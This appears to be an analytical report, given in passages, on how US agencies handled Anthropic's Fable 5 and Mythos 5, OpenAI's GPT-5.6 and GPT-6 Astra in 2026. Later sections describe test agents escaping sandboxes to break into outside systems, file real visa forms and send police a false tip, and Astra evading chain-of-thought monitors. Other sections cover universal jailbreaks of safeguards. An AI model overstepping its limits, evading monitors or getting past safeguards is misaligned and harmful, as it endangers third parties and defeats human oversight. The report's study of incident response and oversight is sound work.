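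On 18 June, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order and the evidence for it, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked who had prepared the technical evaluations, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, whether the department had skipped the notice and interagency steps that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They requested answers by 26 June, and the department began to relent that day.

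### What Anthropic changed, and who approved it

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington over the first weekend, and they met officials almost daily. According to a US official cited by Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough, and the company made more.

The main result was a new classifier trained to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, Fable notifies the user and passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

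The company also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published nothing to confirm this, and the claim seems to conflict with the report that CAISI rejected the first changes. Both could be true if CAISI's testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

The Commerce Department lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to have access to Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The licence requirement also ended for foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of partners at any time, according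 to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The department released Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It could name every organisation that would receive Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that, as of 27 June, several agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree. They evidently agreed within days, because Lutnick lifted the whole order on 30 June. He made the formal decision, and CAISI and the NSA judged the technical work. None of them published the standard that the new safeguards had to meet.

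Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, citing Reuters, quotes the terms of the letter that ended the order. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government of any malicious activity, and to work with it "on protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. *Anthropic Export Controls*, a report in The AZB, a minor outlet, says the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The commitment on future models gives officials a continuing role in Anthropic's releases, though it is unclear whether they could enforce it without imposing another order.

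Anthropic announced more detailed commitments of its own. It would give designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, provide computing power for their research, and report significant jailbreaks quickly.

It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute on 12 June, but it would have let Amodei and Lutnick argue about specific criteria instead of whether the jailbreak was serious.

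### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave his reason in the 12 June letter, and the public learned of it on 15 June, when Reuters saw a copy. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick did not explain in the letter what those users would do with them.

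Other accounts point to a more specific worry about China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor also described American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If those suspicions were well founded, they were a good reason to check who had Mythos 5. But they had little to do with Amazon's jailbreak of Fable, and removing a few partners would have addressed them more directly than cutting off every foreigner.

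Officials also defended the order as a last resort. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access. That is probably true, but Anthropic had 90 minutes and no description of the threat, so it could not easily judge whether a pause was warranted. A few days' notice, with the evidence, would have been a much better test of its willingness to cooperate.

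### The objections

Anthropic mainly objected that no developer could meet the standard the order implied. It argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. Only days earlier, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, but he wanted third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Developers had no published technical threshold in June. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included such thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its methods of assessment secret.

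Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, but told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He pointed to the review in Executive Order 14409 as the current framework, and added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow it. Because Kessler runs export controls, his statement makes it hard for developers to regard the review as purely voluntary.

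The order also took the models away from defenders. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and Cairncross on 14 June to lift it. Axios reported that losing the models had hurt allies' cyber capabilities, and European officials complained to Semafor that they now depended on decisions in Washington. When the order ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. A Commerce Department spokesman answered the criticism by citing how quickly the department had resolved its concerns.

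In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington had built a "kill switch" against Europe. He allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but does not accept that it deliberately targeted allies. Americans lost the models too, which supports his view of the intent. But a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable would have lost it whatever Lutnick intended, so his argument does not resolve the European worry about dependence.

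Some critics suspected that the order was a continuation of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave them grounds for suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein also noted reports that the government planned no similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

The quick settlement fits poorly with a plan to punish Anthropic. The department lifted the order in under three weeks, and Lutnick and Bessent reportedly helped to calm the dispute. The alarm had also come from one of Anthropic's own investors, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On the day the department let Mythos 5 return to some users, OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 that the White House had requested. Even so, hostility may well have made officials less patient on 12 June.

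Other developers could take the order as a warning, whichever explanation was right. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios the day after the order, which the person called a de facto licensing regime.

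## GPT-5.6: two White House offices ask for a limited release

Twelve days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that, at the federal government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. OpenAI disliked the arrangement but agreed to it, although neither office behind the request had the power to require it. OpenAI released the model to the partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July.

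### From the first briefings to the public release

OpenAI staff had been previewing the model to government agencies for about a month, including in early June, when Altman was in Washington, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, which summarises a report by The Information. A source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fear of the same treatment therefore wasn't why OpenAI began the talks, though it may have affected how they ended.

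On Monday 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, and met little political resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the updated model rivalled Mythos and scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws. The calm reception made it harder to tell what had alarmed officials about Anthropic's models.

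On Wednesday Altman told staff about the limited preview and discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's models offline. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The reports don't establish which conversation came first, so Lutnick may have prompted OpenAI's decision or discussed one it had already made.

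Altman set out the plan in a memo on Thursday and hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. The Information reported the memo, and Axios then learned from a source that the request for a limited release had come from ONCD and OSTP. OpenAI complied on Friday 26 June by opening the preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and planned to add more the following week. That was far fewer than the 100 or more institutions that the Commerce Department let return to Mythos 5 the same day.

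OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 7 July that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on Thursday. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light. A White House official rejected the term and said "no such permission is required or granted". But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership.

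Altman told CNBC on release day that there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with senior officials. Fortune names two of them, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and neither runs ONCD or OSTP. The request may have come from two advisory offices, but OpenAI was also negotiating with a cabinet secretary who could cut off foreign users' access by sending a letter.

### Who chose the partners

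Reports disagree on whether the government approved each customer or only learned who the customers were. Altman wrote in his memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*, which also covers the OpenAI story. OpenAI's public post instead describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

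The difference would matter if officials objected to a name. Suppose OpenAI proposed 25 organisations and officials objected to five. OpenAI could admit all 25 if it only had to share the names, but only 20 if officials had to approve each one.

OpenAI's executives described the procedure to reporters on 26 June. Fortune (2026) and WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* both report that OpenAI sent the government a list and got feedback on it. OpenAI also described the first users as customers the government had approved. This account largely settles how the partners were chosen. OpenAI nominated them and treated the government's feedback as approval. OpenAI's public post is accurate but leaves out that feedback. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* wrongly calls the customers "handpicked" by the government,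 since the names came from OpenAI.

The reports don't mention any company that officials turned down. Officials may have accepted the whole list within an hour, or OpenAI may have left off companies it expected them to reject. Either way, the approval had no legal force, and OpenAI could have ignored an objection if it was prepared to accept the consequences.

Much less is known about how officials decided which customers to approve. OpenAI's executives told reporters they couldn't share details of the process, and the White House did not immediately answer WIRED's questions. OpenAI did not name the partners, but The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that 20 of them got access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. OpenAI planned to include some international partners in the next group, so officials evidently did not require every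 customer to be American.

Without the names, it is hard to judge what the preview was for. A limited release helps defenders if it goes to people who maintain widely used software or run important infrastructure. Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners, so anyone could check whether they fit that description. OpenAI's 20 recipients might have been similar, or they might have been large customers who wanted a better coding assistant. In the second case, the preview would have delayed attackers' access without giving defenders much of a head start.

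### What ONCD and OSTP can do about a release

A law that licenses a product usually does several things. American drug law, for example, forbids a company to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, sets the standard the drug must meet, penalizes selling without approval, and lets a rejected company appeal.

The statutes of ONCD and OSTP contain no comparable provision for AI models. ONCD's duty to consult private companies plausibly covers advising OpenAI to slow its release, but OpenAI is free to disagree.

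OSTP's position is weaker because its main job is to advise the president, not to deal with companies. The president may have assigned it the work on GPT-5.6, though there is no public record of this. Such an assignment would explain why the office was involved, but it would not give the office any power over private companies that the president lacked.

Both offices therefore had a lawful basis for asking, and OpenAI had a lawful right to refuse. Executive Order 14409 did not change this. Its voluntary review was also unfinished, and the request differed from it in several ways:

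| Step | Section 3 of the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models count | The NSA's director determines, using a classified threshold | Officials considered the model "Mythos-like"; no threshold existed |
| Government access before partners | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Previews for agencies over about a month |
| Choosing partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback |
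| Moving from partners to the public | No provision | 13 days, with more testing and talks |

The choice of partners was close to what the order envisaged, but the decision to restrict the model departed from it, because the request came from ONCD and OSTP and no public account shows that the NSA assessed GPT-5.6. Without a threshold for covered models, OpenAI could not have known in June whether GPT-5.6 would count as one.

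In the last step, which went furthest beyond the order, OpenAI kept testing and talking with officials for nearly two weeks after partners got the model. The expectation that it would do so came from the request, not the order.

The White House official who denied giving permission cited the order's bar on mandatory licensing. That bar suggests OpenAI could legally have released the model without approval, but it does not establish what officials told the company. According to a source cited by Tom's Hardware, Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If that is true, "asked" understates the pressure on the company. Both accounts come from unnamed people, and the official had an obvious reason to play down any pressure.

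### Why a company complies anyway

A company may comply with a request it could lawfully refuse if it thinks refusing would leave it worse off. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic resist such a request and receive a binding order the same day. By 24 June, Anthropic's newest models had been offline for 12 days, and nobody knew when they would return.

An order against OpenAI was not certain, so this threat alone may not explain its decision. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. If a day of shutdown and a day of limited preview did equal harm to OpenAI, complying would have made sense only if it thought an order was at least two-thirds likely. But a shutdown does more harm per day, because customers have already built their work around the product. A delay announced in advance also damages a company's reputation less than a sudden withdrawal.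 Complying could therefore have made sense even if an order was fairly unlikely.

OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by waiting. Anthropic's best public model was offline until 1 July, so OpenAI was not losing customers to it during the first few days of the preview. Fortune reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the launch, and OpenAI wrote in its post that it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain how people might use the model. OpenAI might have delayed the launch somewhat even without the request, but it probably would not have involved the government in giving feedback on each customer.

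OpenAI had also confidentially filed to list its shares in the US, according to *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An open fight with the White House would make investors worry that the government might take the company's main product off the market. But OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027 to list, according to the same report, so the listing was a weaker motive to avoid a fight in June than it would have been shortly before a sale.

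Federal contracts may have given OpenAI another reason to avoid a dispute. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic had shown that an AI company could lose business by quarreling with one part of the government. No report describes a similar threat against OpenAI, so this motive is an inference from its position.

In its post of 26 June, OpenAI explained the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the framework under the executive order and on a "repeatable process" for later releases. Companies did not have to comply to have a say in the rules, since Anthropic also got to comment on the draft framework. But by complying, OpenAI could hope to gain goodwill and an example of a short preview to cite against proposals for longer ones.

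These motives would also apply to other large developers, but with different weight, so the same polite request can affect two companies very differently. A company with no federal business and no foreign users would have less to lose by refusing, while one with a finished model and a strong rival already on the market would lose more by waiting.

### Which agencies tested the model

CAISI did the government's additional testing before the wide release, according to Axios' source. There is no public evidence that ONCD or OSTP tested anything, and neither office is set up to do so. They had to rely on CAISI, other agencies, or what OpenAI's experts told them.

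CAISI's findings are not public. OpenAI published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks, with the preview and an updated one at the public release. In its sections on biological and cyber capabilities and on safeguards, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results from several outside testers but none from CAISI. The table of contents for the earlier GPT-5.5 card lists a section on a CAISI evaluation of biological risks. The halt in CAISI's publications might explain the omission, but the GPT-5.6 card doesn't give a reason.

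The card includes UK AISI's results, so the public can learn more about how GPT-5.6 did in the British government's tests than in the American government's. The institute had early access to Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string, Sol scored 95%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. The margins of error were about ten points each, so the gap could be due to chance.

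Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 was clearer in a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Sol did not finish a second simulation with more defences, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and was directed to attack. AISI cautioned that real networks are larger and more complicated.

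Irregular, a private security lab, found a smaller improvement and judged Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger in offensive ability. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that required finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, and none of the nine hardest. Some of the flaws it found were serious and affected widely used systems, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe ones.

These results partly support the officials' description of the model as "Mythos-like". So does OpenAI's post, in which the company claims that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview at building exploits for a browser component while producing about a third as much text. A source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. But Irregular's findings suggest that limiting the release of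 GPT-5.6 would protect less than the comparison with Mythos implies, because anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

OpenAI rated Sol's cyber capability "High", the second-highest level in its risk framework. The highest level, "Critical", covers models that can produce working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human help. Sol fell short of that level in OpenAI's tests mainly because it had trouble identifying which of the flaws it found deserved more work.

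### The safeguards before and after the preview

The most important findings concerned OpenAI's safeguards, which UK AISI attacked and OpenAI repaired over several rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. This account comes from OpenAI's card, and a company has little reason to invent results that reflect badly on it.

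They also expose a weakness in OpenAI's own testing. The company had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common type of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, and fixes reduced this to zero. But the zero applies only to that jailbreak, and human experts at AISI then found others, so the figure alone would have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

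The comparison with Anthropic is awkward for the administration, which has not published a standard that explains why Fable 5 had to be taken offline but GPT-5.6 could be released. The Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 offline although testers found no universal jailbreak in it before launch, while GPT-5.6 went to the public although AISI, a government institute, had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected more. The two results are not directly comparable, because AISI could see the private reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and live feedback from its classifiers, which real attackers could not. The officials may also have thought Mythos 5 more dangerous than Sol.

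The July system card includes AISI results and a section on private testers, both of which are missing from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Four private organisations had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI says that before launch it fixed everything they found. The July card also describes a "more conservative approach" that gives users the option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

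OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure does not measure what the company changed between June and July. On OpenAI's own test set, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of high-risk cyber cases in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. These results show no sign of a large improvement during the preview, although the overall system includes other protections.

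In July OpenAI also wrote that it was taking extra steps to restrict access to its most permissive cyber tools by high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions. The June card describes the same access programme but doesn't mention these steps. This addition fits the officials' concerns more closely, and officials worried about China may have asked for it, but OpenAI doesn't attribute it to them.

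Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during its talks with officials. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to flatter the officials, whose goodwill he needed. The best-documented repairs to the safeguards followed the work of British and private testers. The two weeks probably still did some good, because OpenAI spent at least part of them repairing the safeguards while few people had the model.

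### Testing time and an informal veto

Officials had a reasonable case for delay. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because of the model's capability, not because it had decided to take a stricter approach, and that it wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards. AISI's jailbreaks show that this concern was justified. The formal procedure was not due until August, and a public release is hard to reverse. A two-week wait was a small burden compared with that risk.

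GPT-5.5-Cyber makes the case less convincing as a consistent policy. That model scored 85.6% on CyberGym four days before the preview of Sol, which scored 83.6% with its protections switched off. The tests may have used different conditions, but capability alone doesn't explain why officials asked for a limited release of Sol and made no reported request about GPT-5.5-Cyber. The likely explanation is that GPT-5.5-Cyber was part of OpenAI's work with security companies and researchers, whereas GPT-5.6 was going to everyone who used ChatGPT. A rule based on both capability and audience would be sensible, and officials could have announced it.

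Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 for two weeks and learned just as much if OpenAI alone had chosen the preview's customers. When officials influence that choice, they affect which companies get a better tool before their competitors.

One argument for giving officials some say over the customer list is that they may know things OpenAI does not, such as that a foreign intelligence service has penetrated a company or that a small supplier is vital to the power grid. This would justify warning OpenAI about particular companies, with reasons where secrecy allows. It is a weaker argument for requiring officials to approve every customer under criteria that neither the customers nor, apparently, OpenAI could describe.

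Outside critics focused on the informality. WIRED wrote that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed very voluntary, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* expressed similar doubts. Gold reports that AI companies were confused about who was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order against Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, head of Public First, a political group that supports AI safety rules, had called the handling of Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He accepted that the government should be able to recall a dangerous model, provided it did so openly and fairly.

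The GPT-5.6 request can fairly be called "opaque". A bank that wanted the model on 26 June and was left off the list could not find out why, or even who had decided. OpenAI could point to the government's feedback, and the White House could say the choice was OpenAI's. "Lawless" is too strong, because officials are allowed to make such requests and OpenAI is allowed to agree.

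## GPT-6 Astra and the agent break-ins: agencies turn to incident response

On 3 September 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became publicly available, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was considerably better at hacking. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, and there is no public sign that officials had asked for this restriction.

Over the summer, AI agents that developers were still training or testing had broken into real companies and used real government websites, and some of the owners found out months later. A review shortly before release comes too late to prevent such harm, which happens while only the developer has access to the model. In October, federal agencies published advice on what developers should do, and whom they should tell, when an agent gets out of a test.

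### What US agencies did about Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level on the company's risk scale. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed the rating. Astra was the first model to receive it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

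OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company gave Astra 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

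OpenAI wrote the threshold and judged that Astra had passed it. *Path to Astra* names no government tester and mentions neither Executive Order 14409 nor the voluntary framework that the White House had declared finished a month earlier. The safety overview that opens OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names no US agency either.

UK AISI tested Astra before its release and published results. CAISI may also have tested the model. Its agreement with OpenAI covers testing before release, and in August OpenAI planned to involve relevant government agencies, SiliconANGLE reported. But CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments in June, so the absence of a CAISI report on Astra does not show whether the agency tested it.

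The US government's best-documented role is as a user. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the "alpha testers" with full access to Astra's cyber functions included the government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so it is unclear whether the NSA, CISA or some other agency got the model. Alpha testers try out a product and report problems, which could produce useful findings but is a different job from judging whether the product is safe to release.

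This arrangement doesn't appear to follow the procedure in the executive order, under which the government may get a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Public accounts put the government in the same group as the companies and don't mention earlier access. OpenAI might still have used the framework without saying so, because the order calls for nondisclosure conditions.

The White House also probably did not request this restriction, although it had requested the one on GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI said publicly that the government had asked for the limited preview and that the company disliked the arrangement. It would have had the same reason to say so in September. OpenAI's own rules are enough to explain the restriction, because they require stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level.

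Those safeguards had improved in OpenAI's tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though the classifiers around it might have stopped some of those. No US agency has published a check of these figures, and one would be useful because AISI repeatedly got past the safeguards on GPT-5.6.

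### The agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers usually test an agent's hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed-off set of computers with practice targets. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent may reach real machines outside it.

AI models repeatedly affected outside organizations' systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A malicious software package from an Anthropic test ended up on 15 outside systems. A Meta model hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test, according to a press report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. An OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Some other episodes involved no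 break-in. One Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete applications this way between May and August.

The total is uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which involved an outside party. Adding other documented cases brings the writer's tally to over 80. The true figure may well lie between the two, since a security firm benefits from a high number and the developers from a low one.

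### Who learned of the incidents, and when

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

For at least the first six weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, so a rule requiring prompt reporting would have made no difference during that time. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Some of this delay may have been reasonable, because a company needs to establish which system its agent entered and what it did there. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later, which would have let the agency that runs the portal start checking its logs sooner.

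An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July. Anthropic did not notice for 72 days, which accounted for nearly all of the delay before it notified the department in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the episode. Anthropic itself also reported the visa applications to the government. The State Department said it had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised its systems.

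Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. A company with good security staff can detect such an attack, but a hospital or a small town's police force may never notice one.

In each case, the developer decided whom to tell and when. None of the accounts mentions an early warning to CISA, which could have passed it on to other organisations with similar systems.

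### A new kind of incident

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. CAISI developed them with CISA and the NSA's AI security centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The work had begun before most of the break-ins became public. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to include AI in existing incident-response methods, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined the problem for that workshop.

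The document defines a "control incident". This is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator put in place to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The controls can be implicit. An agent that transfers money during a coding task can therefore cause a control incident even if nobody thought to write a rule against it. (The document's full term is "super intelligence control incident", because of Trump's order on terminology.)

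In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, according to National Law Review, which gives the most detailed account of the document.

The cases already described fall on different sides of the line:

- The visa applications look like a control incident only. The model left its practice environment, but it did not break into anything.
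- The attack on Hugging Face was both, since the agents went beyond their task and compromised another company's systems.
- CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in 2025, in which planted instructions took over the agent, would be a cybersecurity incident if a criminal did it. It would not be a control incident, because the guidance treats actions directed by an attacker as instructed.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not count as a control incident either, because the model did what the researchers asked. The October document deals with models that exceed their instructions on their own, whereas in June the Commerce Department and the White House were worried about people misusing a model.

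Some of the summer's cases are harder to classify. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's test machines were on the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A model that attacks a real company under those conditions may be doing what its operator asked. The break-in would still be a cybersecurity incident and a serious failure by the people running the test, but a developer could argue that it was not a control incident.

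The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Suppose an agent tries a dozen times to reach an outside server and the network blocks every attempt. No harm results, but the developer learns that only one barrier stood between the agent and the internet. Hoefer argues for collecting such reports across companies because they can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

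### The ten practices

The practices follow the order in which an organisation would need them:

| Stage | Practices | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1 and 2 | Limit what agents can access, build ways to stop them quickly, rehearse, and assess the risk before a run begins |
| Detect | 3 and 4 | Monitor what agents do, and test and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5 and 6 | Preserve evidence, shut down the activity and pause similar agents |
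| Recover | 7 | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8, 9 and 10 | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a copy of a hospital's booking system. Under the first two practices, the agent can access only what the task requires, and its network traffic goes through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before the test starts. According to the document, operators should expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so they need further defences for when the first fails.

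The agent finds a gap anyway and reaches the real booking system. The developer may have planted a canary, such as a fake password that no legitimate process would use, and an alarm goes off when the agent tries it. The developer then shuts down that agent, pauses similar ones, cancels any passwords the agent obtained and looks for any way back in that it might have left itself. The developer keeps the model's weights, the logs and a record of the actions its controls rejected, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

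People have to verify the key facts. If the developer uses AI models to help, the guidance is that some should come from a different model family, presumably because closely related models may share blind spots.

Before restarting the test, the developer replays the agent's actions to confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught them. If the incident happened during training, a careless correction could teach the model to hide its break-ins instead of avoiding them, because training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. The guidance therefore calls for recovery methods that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

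Finally, the developer tells the hospital and gives its security staff a timeline and transcripts. It makes any report the law requires, which may include one to CISA. Under the guidance, it should then voluntarily share information with CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre about what the agent did and why.

The advice to test the monitors is particularly relevant to Astra. OpenAI stops suspicious activity partly by having other AI systems read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The system card reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol when it hasn't been told to break them. But if a later model is both harder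 to monitor and less obedient, an incident like the one in Philadelphia could take even longer than 72 days to discover.

### What a voluntary document can do

Developers do not have to follow the practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, NIST calls the text a "voluntary document", and CISA said it was aimed particularly at unreleased, cutting-edge agents with reduced safeguards. Laws that require reports of cybersecurity incidents still apply, but they were not written for incidents such as an agent filing a visa application.

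Courts could give the document some force. National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and its definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. If someone sues a developer over an agent's break-in, a judge may ask why the company ignored published federal advice. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general already sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

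Mitiga's co-founder argues in TechRadar that the document serves the laboratories and leaves their victims exposed. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, was testing an agent when one reached its systems. The article also criticises the document's monitoring list (the model, its supporting software, the host computer and the network) for omitting the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The victim's own records of these would be independent evidence because the agent did not write them.

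The second criticism is fair, and a later edition could easily fix the omission. The first is only partly fair, because the guidance does ask developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. The guidance is weaker on timing. It asks for public disclosure as early as feasible, and OpenAI could have said that 10 September met that standard. Neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions a deadline in days for telling a victim.

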